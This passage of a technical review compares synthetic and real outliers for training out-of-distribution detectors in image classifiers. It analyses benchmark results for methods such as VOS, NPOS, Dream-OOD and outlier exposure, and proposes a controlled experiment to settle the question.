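The table gives the ImageNet-100 results of Du and colleagues, averaged over four OOD test sets. The first two rows are post-hoc scores on a classifier trained without outliers.

| Method | Hours | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 8.2 | 48.68 | 89.46 | 87.64 |
| ReAct | 8.2 | 41.17 | 91.64 | 87.64 |
| GAN samples | 13.4 | 85.42 | 66.98 | 79.52 |
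| VOS | 8.2 | 49.02 | 90.03 | 87.50 |
| NPOS | 8.4 | 44.00 | 89.04 | 85.37 |
| Dream-OOD | 26.8 | 38.76 | 92.02 | 87.54 |

Dream-OOD did best on both measures, but its lead over ReAct, which needs no extra training, was small. Dream-OOD took 18.6 extra hours. Its FPR95 was 2.4 percentage points lower than ReAct's, and its AUROC was 0.38 higher, which is about the standard deviation of Dream-OOD's AUROC over three runs (0.4). The comparison doesn't include ReAct applied to the network trained with Dream-OOD's images, so the gains from the two methods might add up.

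Outliers that took less compute to generate did worse than ReAct. VOS had almost the same FPR95 as the energy score. NPOS lowered FPR95 by 4.7 points but also lowered classification accuracy by 2.3 points. The GAN samples made both detection and accuracy much worse.

### What the averages hide

The same results look different when split by test set. The table shows FPR95, with the k-NN distance as another post-hoc score.

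| Method | Plants | Places scenes | SUN scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance | 28.7 | 65.8 | 58.1 | 12.9 |
| ReAct | 22.4 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 59.3 |
| VOS | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 66.1 |
| NPOS | 53.8 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 9.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 24.1 | 39.9 | 36.9 | 54.0 |

NPOS beats VOS on average only because of textures. Without them, NPOS has an average FPR95 of 55.7%, compared with 43.3% for VOS. The k-NN distance, which uses no outliers, also does far better on textures than on scenes, so part of the success of NPOS on textures may come from the compact clusters that its classification loss produces.

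On CIFAR-100, the differences between test sets are even larger:

| Method | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 84.90 | 82.05 | 81.75 | 73.55 | 78.70 | 80.19 |
| VOS | 78.50 | 84.55 | 59.05 | 72.45 | 75.35 | 73.98 |
| NPOS | 11.14 | 79.08 | 56.27 | 51.72 | 35.20 | 46.68 |
| Dream-OOD | 58.75 | 70.85 | 24.25 | 1.10 | 46.60 | 40.31 |

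Dream-OOD rejected almost every iSUN image and accepted 71% of those from Places365, although both sets consist of scenes. Resizing, which strongly affected the results of NCIS, is a more likely cause of this gap than subject matter. Dream-OOD's training images may have been shrunk in the same way as the iSUN images, but Du and colleagues didn't test this.

Without iSUN, Dream-OOD's average FPR95 rises to 50.1%, and NPOS has the best average at 45.4%. Dream-OOD still has the higher AUROC, at 87.8% compared with 86.0% for NPOS. These averages weight every test set equally, regardless of how often a deployed classifier will encounter house numbers or textures. Someone who expects unfamiliar scenes would learn more from the Places365 column.

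### The same method on another network

The 44.00% for NPOS is much higher than the 5.76% that Tao and colleagues reported on ImageNet-100 with CLIP. The table shows how FPR95 changes with the network. Its first two rows come from Tao and colleagues and the last from Du and colleagues.

| Network | Energy score | VOS | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP transformer, fine-tuned | 19.27 | 19.16 | 5.76 |
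| ResNet-101, trained from scratch | 70.05 | 56.99 | 31.13 |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 48.68 | 49.02 | 44.00 |

Pretraining probably explains most of the fall. When Tao and colleagues replaced CLIP's transformer with a convolutional network also pretrained by CLIP's developers, the FPR95 of NPOS rose only to 7.94%. With no pretraining, it was 31.13%. CLIP was trained on varied captioned pictures, very likely including plants and landscapes, so it can already distinguish many unfamiliar objects from the known classes. Even without fine-tuning, it had a lower FPR95 than any method on the ResNet-34.

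Several differences could account for the other 13 points. ResNet-34 is a smaller network. Tao and colleagues trained from scratch for 500 epochs, whereas Du and colleagues' NPOS training took barely longer than 100 epochs of ordinary training. The known classes also differ, because each group drew 100 ImageNet classes at random and only 10 appear in both selections.

NPOS beat VOS on all three networks, but the margin ranged from 5 to 26 points. Gao, He and Pu found the opposite order on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, where FPR95 was 60.3% for VOS and 91.8% for NPOS, and NPOS's AUROC was 52.2%, close to chance. They scored every synthesis method by energy, which may not suit NPOS because its own score uses the similarity between features and class prototypes. Network size alone may matter less, since BOOD's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 stayed between 10.7% and 11.2% when Liao and colleagues used a ResNet-18,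 a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50.

### Outliers from the diffusion model's latent space

Gao, He and Pu use a diffusion model without making pictures. They argue that generating outliers in pixel space "may complicate network training", and that a few outliers from a more compact space are enough. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed representation of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the result into pixels at the end. Their method, Outlier-Aware Learning (OAL), skips the decoder:

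1. Extract features from the training images with a vision transformer that already classifies them well, and find low-density vectors as in NPOS.
2. Use these vectors as prompts for Stable Diffusion and keep the latents.
3. Average each latent over its channels and rows. At Stable Diffusion's usual size, this reduces 16,384 numbers to 64, one for each column of the image.
4. Train a ResNet-18 to reduce the mutual information between its ID features and both kinds of outlier, the vectors from step 1 and the averaged latents.
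5. At the same time, train it to imitate the transformer's outputs and features, a technique called knowledge distillation.

It is unclear why the outliers should help. One number per column can hardly describe an image's content. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Reducing it doesn't necessarily move two groups apart. For example, two dice thrown separately have no mutual information, but they show the same range of numbers.

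The ablation on CIFAR-100 doesn't show a benefit from the latents either:

| Version | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, energy score | 55.83 | 80.85 |
| Distillation only | 51.45 | 83.50 |
| Distillation and low-density vectors | 48.72 | 84.41 |
| Both kinds of outlier, no distillation | 55.93 | 80.12 |
| Full method, mean of three runs | 51.30 | 83.36 |

On average, the full method does no better than distillation alone, and the outliers don't help without distillation. Gao, He and Pu credit the latents with an improvement, citing the best of the three runs, which reached 47.00%.

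They also report that OAL beats Dream-OOD on Places365, with an FPR95 of 41.1% against 70.9%. But the energy score of an ordinary classifier already had an FPR95 of 44.6% in their setup, compared with 82.1% in Du and colleagues' setup. OAL therefore improved on its baseline by 3.5 points, while Dream-OOD improved on its own by 11.2. On SVHN, OAL was slightly worse than its baseline. OAL takes little compute because it makes only 300 outliers, but these results give little reason to think that latents are better than pictures.

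### What a picture adds

An outlier image can train the whole network, including the early layers that virtual outliers can't train. Du and colleagues also argue that feature vectors lack the fine detail about unfamiliar things that pixels carry. Outlier images should therefore help most with near-OOD images, where the network may have to learn new visual distinctions.

Liao and colleagues tested networks trained with ImageNet-100 on two near-OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-Hard. The average FPR95 was 67.2% for Dream-OOD and 64.9% for BOOD, so both detectors accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images. The test included no feature-space method. In Karzanov and Detyniecki's 2026 tests, GCOS, which generates no images, nearly matched the average AUROC of NCIS and beat Dream-OOD's.

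A fairer test would train two copies of the same classifier, one on low-density vectors and the other on images that Stable Diffusion generated from those vectors. The NPOS results in Du and colleagues' tables come closest to this comparison, but NPOS uses a different feature space and a different loss.

The second advantage of images is that people can inspect them. This is how Du and colleagues noticed that averaged class vectors often produce images of known classes. If none of 300 images chosen at random from the 100,000 shows a known class, the share of the full set that does is probably below 1%. Inspection is much less useful for finding traces of resizing, which a person may not notice.

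### Newer image methods and old baselines

Since 2024, image methods have widened their lead over ReAct on ImageNet-100. With the same type of network and the same test sets, BOOD, NCIS and GOOD (with the energy score) had an FPR95 about 6 to 10 points lower than ReAct's. Generated images can therefore lower FPR95 by several points more than Dream-OOD's results suggested.

It is unclear how much of this comes from better outliers. Liao and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the features, as Dream-OOD does, instead of searching for the decision boundary. This gave an FPR95 of 19.0% on CIFAR-100, against 40.3% for Dream-OOD and 10.7% for BOOD. More than two thirds of BOOD's improvement over Dream-OOD therefore doesn't depend on the boundary search. That part may come from the choice of features, the training of the encoder or the handling of the images.

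The feature-space results in this comparison have hardly changed. Liao and colleagues reprint the 2023 figures for VOS and NPOS exactly, so their tables compare new image methods with old runs of the vector methods. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) also uses the ResNet-34 benchmark. It generates outliers using optimal transport, a way of matching one distribution to another with the least total movement. It reports better results than VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD, but claims only "near state-of-the-art" performance overall.

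## Can synthetic outliers replace real ones?

Virtual outliers came close to real ones when Du and colleagues trained object detectors on PASCAL-VOC and tested them on unfamiliar objects from COCO. An ordinary detector, scored by energy, had an AUROC of 83.69%. VOS raised it to 88.70%, and outlier exposure with real objects from OpenImages raised it to 90.18%. VOS therefore gave about three quarters of the gain from real outliers, without collecting outlier images or removing those that overlapped with the known classes.

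The remaining gap of 1.5 points is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of VOS across three runs (1.2), and Du and colleagues give no spread for outlier exposure. They also changed both the loss and the outliers, and report no run that combines real outliers with the VOS loss, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from the outliers.

### The case for each side

Real outliers are hardest to find when there are many known classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers 40 detection methods, left outlier exposure out of its ImageNet-1K tests because, with a thousand known classes, it was hard to find training images that did not overlap with the test outliers. Poorly chosen outliers can also do harm. Training with house numbers as outliers made a CIFAR-10 classifier worse at rejecting other photographs. A method that synthesizes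 outliers from the training data adapts to whatever the known classes are.

Real outliers have the advantage of carrying information the training data lacks. A set of horse photographs shows no antlers, so a generator trained only on those photographs is unlikely to draw a moose. A real moose photograph also trains the whole network, which a virtual outlier can't do, and it lacks the traces a generator leaves in its images.

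### A shared benchmark

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for each method and tested all the methods on the same images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the near-OOD images came from TinyImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, and the far-OOD images showed handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the near-OOD images came from SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes. The far-OOD images were plants, textures and varied photographs from OpenImages.

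Outlier exposure used real photographs from 597 ImageNet classes for the CIFAR datasets and from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes for ImageNet-200. The training and test outliers shared no classes. The benchmark's previous version had allowed overlap, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

This table gives AUROC on near-OOD images. The softmax and energy columns are for classifiers trained without outliers.

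| Known classes | Softmax score | Energy score | VOS | NPOS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 84.8 |

On far-OOD images, the results were:

| Known classes | Softmax score | Energy score | VOS | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
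| CIFAR-100 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.0 |

VOS performs almost the same as the plain energy score. The two differ by less than 0.4 points in five of the six comparisons. The exception is CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, where VOS is 1.6 points better. In the original VOS paper, virtual outliers raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier by 2.2 points over the energy score, with a different network and different test images.

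Real outliers improved near-OOD detection by 7 and 8 points over the softmax score on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet-200, they improved it by only 1.5 points and made far-OOD detection slightly worse. RegMixup, which augments the training images without using outliers, reached 84.1% on near-OOD images and 90.8% on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200 with the softmax score. This was within a point of outlier exposure on near-OOD images and almost two points better on far-OOD images.

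NPOS did best on the far-OOD images of ImageNet-200, where its AUROC of 94.5% was 5.5 points above that of outlier exposure. On that dataset's near-OOD images, it had the lowest AUROC of the five methods in the table. Some of the far-OOD success may come from its prototype loss, though CIDER, which uses a similar loss without outliers, reached only 90.7%. ASH, a post-hoc score that removes many of the network's activations, reached 93.9% on an ordinary classifier. An engineer who cares only about far-OOD images could therefore get nearly the same result without training on any outliers.

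Kong and Ramanan's GAN method did much worse here than in their own tests. Its AUROC was between 54% and 73% on the six comparisons, whereas they had reported an average of 98.0% for generated features on TinyImageNet. The networks, the datasets and the way of choosing a discriminator all differ. Zhang and colleagues chose the discriminator on validation images whose classes did not appear in the test, and they list Kong and Ramanan among earlier researchers who tuned their settings on test samples.

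In Regmi's 2026 tests, synthetic outliers made by altering training images beat outlier exposure with real ones on all six datasets, but his method also used a stronger test-time score, which may explain part of the gain. On text, generated outliers matched real ones only for subjects far from the known classes.

The main comparison by Karzanov and Detyniecki covers post-hoc scores, virtual outliers and diffusion images on four near-OOD tasks, but it doesn't include a classifier trained on real outliers. Their tasks would make a useful test because real outliers are much harder to obtain for some than for others. Photographs of additional dog breeds are easy to find, while photographs of defective factory parts require someone to find or make the defects.

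### Outliers that resemble the test images

Zhang and colleagues conclude that real outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. The real outliers for the CIFAR datasets come from 597 ImageNet classes, and TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, is also drawn from ImageNet. The class names don't overlap, but the pictures have similar subjects. The validation images also come from TinyImageNet, so settings chosen with them may favour the same kind of picture.

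The original outlier exposure experiments have the same problem, because their training outliers came from Tiny Images, and both CIFAR datasets are subsets of that collection. When CIFAR-100 is the unfamiliar set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the training and test outliers therefore come from the same source, even after exact copies are removed.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) studied this effect in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. On CIFAR-10, using the softmax score, outlier exposure with 300,000 random images raised the average AUROC over six test sets from 93.4% to 98.6%. Replacing those images with YFCC-15M, a much larger collection of web photographs, did not improve the result. They then tested larger images and more finely divided classes, using a ResNet-50 and the largest logit as the score. The table gives AUROC first for unfamiliar classes that differ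 more from the known ones, then for those that differ less.

| Known classes | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 80.3 / 75.1 | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Birds | 88.3 / 79.3 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 75.2 / 70.3 |
| Cars | 94.0 / 82.2 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 84.0 / 71.3 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.6 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

Using scene photographs from Places as outliers improved detection slightly on ImageNet and made it worse everywhere else. On birds, they lowered AUROC by 9.1 points for the easier classes and 5.5 for the harder ones. The more varied YFCC-15M images did even worse, lowering AUROC in all eight tests. Real outliers can therefore be worse than no outliers, and one could not predict this from the excellent CIFAR-10 results.

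Wang and colleagues measured how closely the auxiliary images resembled a test set by averaging the feature-space distances from each unfamiliar test image to its K nearest auxiliary images, then averaging over the test set. Detection got worse as this distance grew, for both small and large images, and a second distance measure showed the same pattern. They also searched the known and auxiliary images together for the nearest neighbours of individual test images. For textures and scenes tested against CIFAR-10, the neighbours came from the auxiliary set, but when ImageNet was the known data, they often came from the known images instead.

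The pattern is convincing, but it doesn't prove that resemblance alone explains the results. A test set far from the auxiliary images may also be close to the known classes, which would make it hard for any method. Some of the larger tests also treat corrupted ImageNet photographs as OOD, and a blurred photograph of a dog will often be closest to another photograph of a dog, however good the auxiliary collection is.

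Resemblance isn't necessarily a flaw either. An engineer does the job well by collecting images similar to those a system will receive. Resemblance inflates a result only if the deployed system receives other kinds of images. Wang and colleagues measured resemblance only for real collections, but the same measurement would be informative for synthetic outliers, since a generator's images may happen to resemble some test sets more than others.

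### Real data behind the synthetic outliers

Lu and colleagues count outlier synthesis as training with only ID data, which is accurate for VOS but not for Dream-OOD and the other methods based on Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's training images almost certainly include many of the plants, scenes and animals in the tests.

Using such a generator differs from outlier exposure mainly in who collected the pictures and how they reach the classifier. It can still save an engineer a lot of work, but a good result doesn't show that the known classes alone contain enough information to teach a classifier about unknown ones. Methods such as VOS, NPOS and pixel shuffling on CIFAR test that claim much more directly, and VOS hardly improved on ordinary training on the shared benchmark.

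The benchmark also shows that real outliers can make detection worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet-200 classifier with real photographs of the 800 remaining classes as outliers, AUROC on far-OOD images fell from 90.1% with the softmax score to 89.0%. This may help explain why, in the Dream-OOD experiments on ImageNet-100, images generated from the names of new classes made detection worse than using no outliers. The generator's style seemed a possible cause, but the Dream-OOD test images, like the benchmark's far-OOD images, showed plants, scenes and textures, so the choice of outlier classes may explain the loss equally well.

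This explanation is uncertain, because the effect of the real photographs varies between experiments. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same 800 classes and the same five test sets, and found that outlier exposure raised far-OOD AUROC from 88.8% to 90.5%, although FPR95 hardly changed. Since two groups disagree about the direction of an effect on one benchmark, gaps of one or two points between real and synthetic outliers deserve little weight.

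Tuning is another way for real outliers to influence a method that supposedly doesn't need them. Lee and colleagues, for instance, chose the settings for their GAN experiments using images from the test datasets. Zhang and colleagues require separate validation classes, which keeps test images out of tuning. But tuning on those classes still requires a small collection of real outliers, so the method avoids real outliers only during training. Outlier exposure also has settings to tune, and a fair comparison would give both methods the same validation images and number of trials.

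### What a diversity theorem can guarantee

Yao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for preferring varied outliers. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, their theorem limits a detector's error on test data as follows:

test error ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ) / 2M) + β

M is the number of training examples, including outliers. The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the family of detectors, and β is a constant that depends on the best achievable error. The reducible error approaches zero as the trained detector approaches an ideal detector for the training data. The square root shrinks as M grows, and is about 0.005 when M = 50,000 and δ = 0.05.

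More examples of the same kind do not reduce the shift error. Many detectors may be ideal for the training data, and the shift error measures how badly the worst of them does on the test data.

An example shows why variety matters. Suppose known inputs lie between 0 and 1 on a line, training outliers lie between 2 and 3, and a detector accepts everything within a single interval. A detector that accepts everything from −100 to 1.5 makes no mistakes on this data, but it accepts almost any unfamiliar input below 0. Adding a million more outliers between 2 and 3 would not rule it out, but adding outliers between −2 and −1 would, because an ideal detector's interval would then have to begin above −1.

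The second theorem follows from this reasoning. It states that if one set of outliers covers everything another covers plus some new classes, the upper limit on the error is no higher for the larger set. The actual error may still rise, since the theorem concerns only the limit. The proof relies on the claim that every ideal detector for the larger set is also ideal for the smaller one. That holds if some available detector makes no mistakes on the larger set, but it can fail if known and unfamiliar inputs look alike.

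The theorem can't rank real outliers against synthetic ones in general, because neither set normally contains the other. A web collection may include moose but no half-dog, half-wolf animals, while a generator may produce those animals but no moose. The theorem does support adding synthetic outliers to real ones, provided all of them are unfamiliar. A generated image of a known class breaks this condition.

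Experiments with a CIFAR-100 classifier support the emphasis on variety. Detection stayed fairly stable when Yao and colleagues reduced the number of auxiliary images but kept all 1,000 categories. Every method they tried became clearly worse when they removed categories while holding the number of images at a tenth of the collection. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly found that 50,000 varied images work almost as well as the full Tiny Images collection.

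Their method, diverseMix, makes synthetic outliers from real ones. It blends two auxiliary images as

outlier = λ × x₁ + (1 − λ) × x₂

and draws λ from a Beta distribution whose average depends on the current classifier. The image that the classifier still finds more familiar gets more weight on average, so the blends concentrate on examples it has yet to learn. The table gives the average FPR95 over six test sets for different ways of using the same auxiliary collection.

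| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, not blended | 5.4 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary random blends | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| diverseMix | 1.9 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet-200, diverseMix lowered FPR95 from 58.1% to 48.6% on far-OOD images, but only from 60.7% to 59.8% on near-OOD images, compared with the same energy-based training on unblended images. Kong and Ramanan had also found that generated features improved a detector trained on real outliers from street scenes. In both cases, the synthetic outliers supplemented real ones, which is easier than replacing them.

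The theory behind diverseMix assumes that a blend of images from two outlier classes belongs to neither class, but it doesn't rule out that the blend belongs to an ID class. Blends of ID images carry the same risk, though it is probably smaller for diverseMix because both starting images are outliers.

### When unfamiliar inputs are not rare

Most feature-space methods draw their outliers from regions where known examples are rare, but a new class may fall elsewhere. Suppose an encoder reduces each image to one number, and horses follow a standard normal distribution. The encoder was not trained to distinguish horses from moose, and it maps moose to a normal distribution with the same mean and half the standard deviation. A detector that rejects the 5% of horses farthest from the mean, those more than 1.96 away, catches fewer than one moose in 10,000. Its AUROC is 30%, because moose tend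 to lie closer to the mean than horses do.

Drawing better samples from the tail can't fix this, because the detector already separates the tail from the centre perfectly, and the moose are in the centre. Training on real moose photographs could make it reject the centre instead, but even the best detector based on this one number would reach an AUROC of only 70%, and it would reject the most typical horses first. Doing better requires changing the encoder, and only training on images can change it. An image generated from a tail vector helps only if it happens to show a relevant difference.

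Encoders do seem to discard such differences. Wang and colleagues recorded the strongest activation at four stages of a ResNet-18. House numbers from SVHN produced very different activations from CIFAR-10 photographs in the early stages, but more similar ones later on. After outlier exposure, the early activations were similar and the differences appeared in the later stages. The strongest activation is a crude summary of a whole layer, so this doesn't show that the full feature vectors overlap. But it fits the idea that training on real outliers helps the network keep information it would otherwise lose.

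The benchmark results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. On far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, the k-NN distance had an AUROC of 90.2%, against 85.2% for the softmax score. On near-OOD images, softmax did better, with 76.0% against 71.1%. NPOS, which selects its outliers by the same kind of distance, also did very well on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200 and poorly on near-OOD ones. Images that differ clearly from the known classes seem to fall in sparse regions more reliably than images that resemble those classes.

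Density also depends on the coordinates used to measure it. If a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, no value is rarer than another. Squaring x keeps the inputs in the same order, but the density of x² is lowest near 1. A method that takes the rarest 5% as its outliers would then choose the inputs with x above 0.95, even though the images are the same. A density threshold therefore makes sense only if the network's features already reflect the differences that matter.

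No amount of ID data can remove the need for such an assumption. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly over ten cells, all unfamiliar inputs fall in one of these cells, but we don't know which, and half of the test inputs are unfamiliar. Someone who knew the cell could reject every input in it and make errors on only 5% of the test inputs, the known ones in that cell. A detector that rejects k cells without this information wrongly rejects a fraction k/10 of the known inputs. Averaged over the ten possible cells, it misses a fraction 1 − k/10 of the unfamiliar ones, so its average error is 50% for every choice of k.

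The ID data is identical in all ten cases, so outliers computed from it can't reveal the right cell, but a few real outliers could. This case is extreme because the unfamiliar inputs lie entirely within the range of the known ones. Synthesis from ID data works when new classes mostly lie outside that range, which depends on both the classes and the encoder.

### An experiment that could settle the question

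A decisive comparison would have to control the information available to each source of outliers. A researcher could start with ImageNet, using the 200 classes of ImageNet-200 as the known classes and the other 800 as the source of real outliers. SSB-hard and NINCO could supply the test images, since their classes lie outside all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researcher would first have to find and remove training photographs that contain unlabelled objects from the test classes.

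The generators must be trained from scratch, without a pretrained text encoder such as CLIP, which would bring in knowledge of the test classes. One generator would learn only from the 200 known classes, and another from all 1,000. The researcher would then train the same classifier in several ways:

| Training outliers | Source of information |
|---|---|
| None | 200 known classes |
| Vectors from low-density regions | 200 known classes |
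| Images from the smaller generator | 200 known classes |
| Real photographs of the other classes | All 1,000 classes |
| Images from the larger generator | All 1,000 classes |
| Real and generated images, half of each | All 1,000 classes |

A fair comparison would give every version that uses outliers the same number of them, with the same loss, test-time score and tuning budget. The validation classes would come from neither the 1,000 training classes nor the test set. All images would go through the same resizing and compression. Generated pictures of known classes, labelled as known, would show whether the classifier was merely rejecting the generator's style. The test should also include blurred and drawn versions of known objects, because Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors tend to flag them as unfamiliar. On ImageNet-1K, including them lowered near-OOD AUROC by more than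 10 points for most methods.

The number of repetitions matters because many of the published gaps are small. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.4. Ten runs reduce this to about 0.2, enough to detect a real difference of one point. Repeating the experiment with other divisions of the classes would show whether the outcome depends on the particular 200 classes chosen. The results should also be broken down by how closely each test class resembles the 800 auxiliary classes, since an average could hide an advantage that exists only for similar classes.

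If images from the smaller generator matched the real photographs, the known classes alone would contain enough information to replace real outliers. If only the larger generator's images matched them, synthetic images could replace the photographs when training the classifier, but someone would still have to collect photographs to train the generator.
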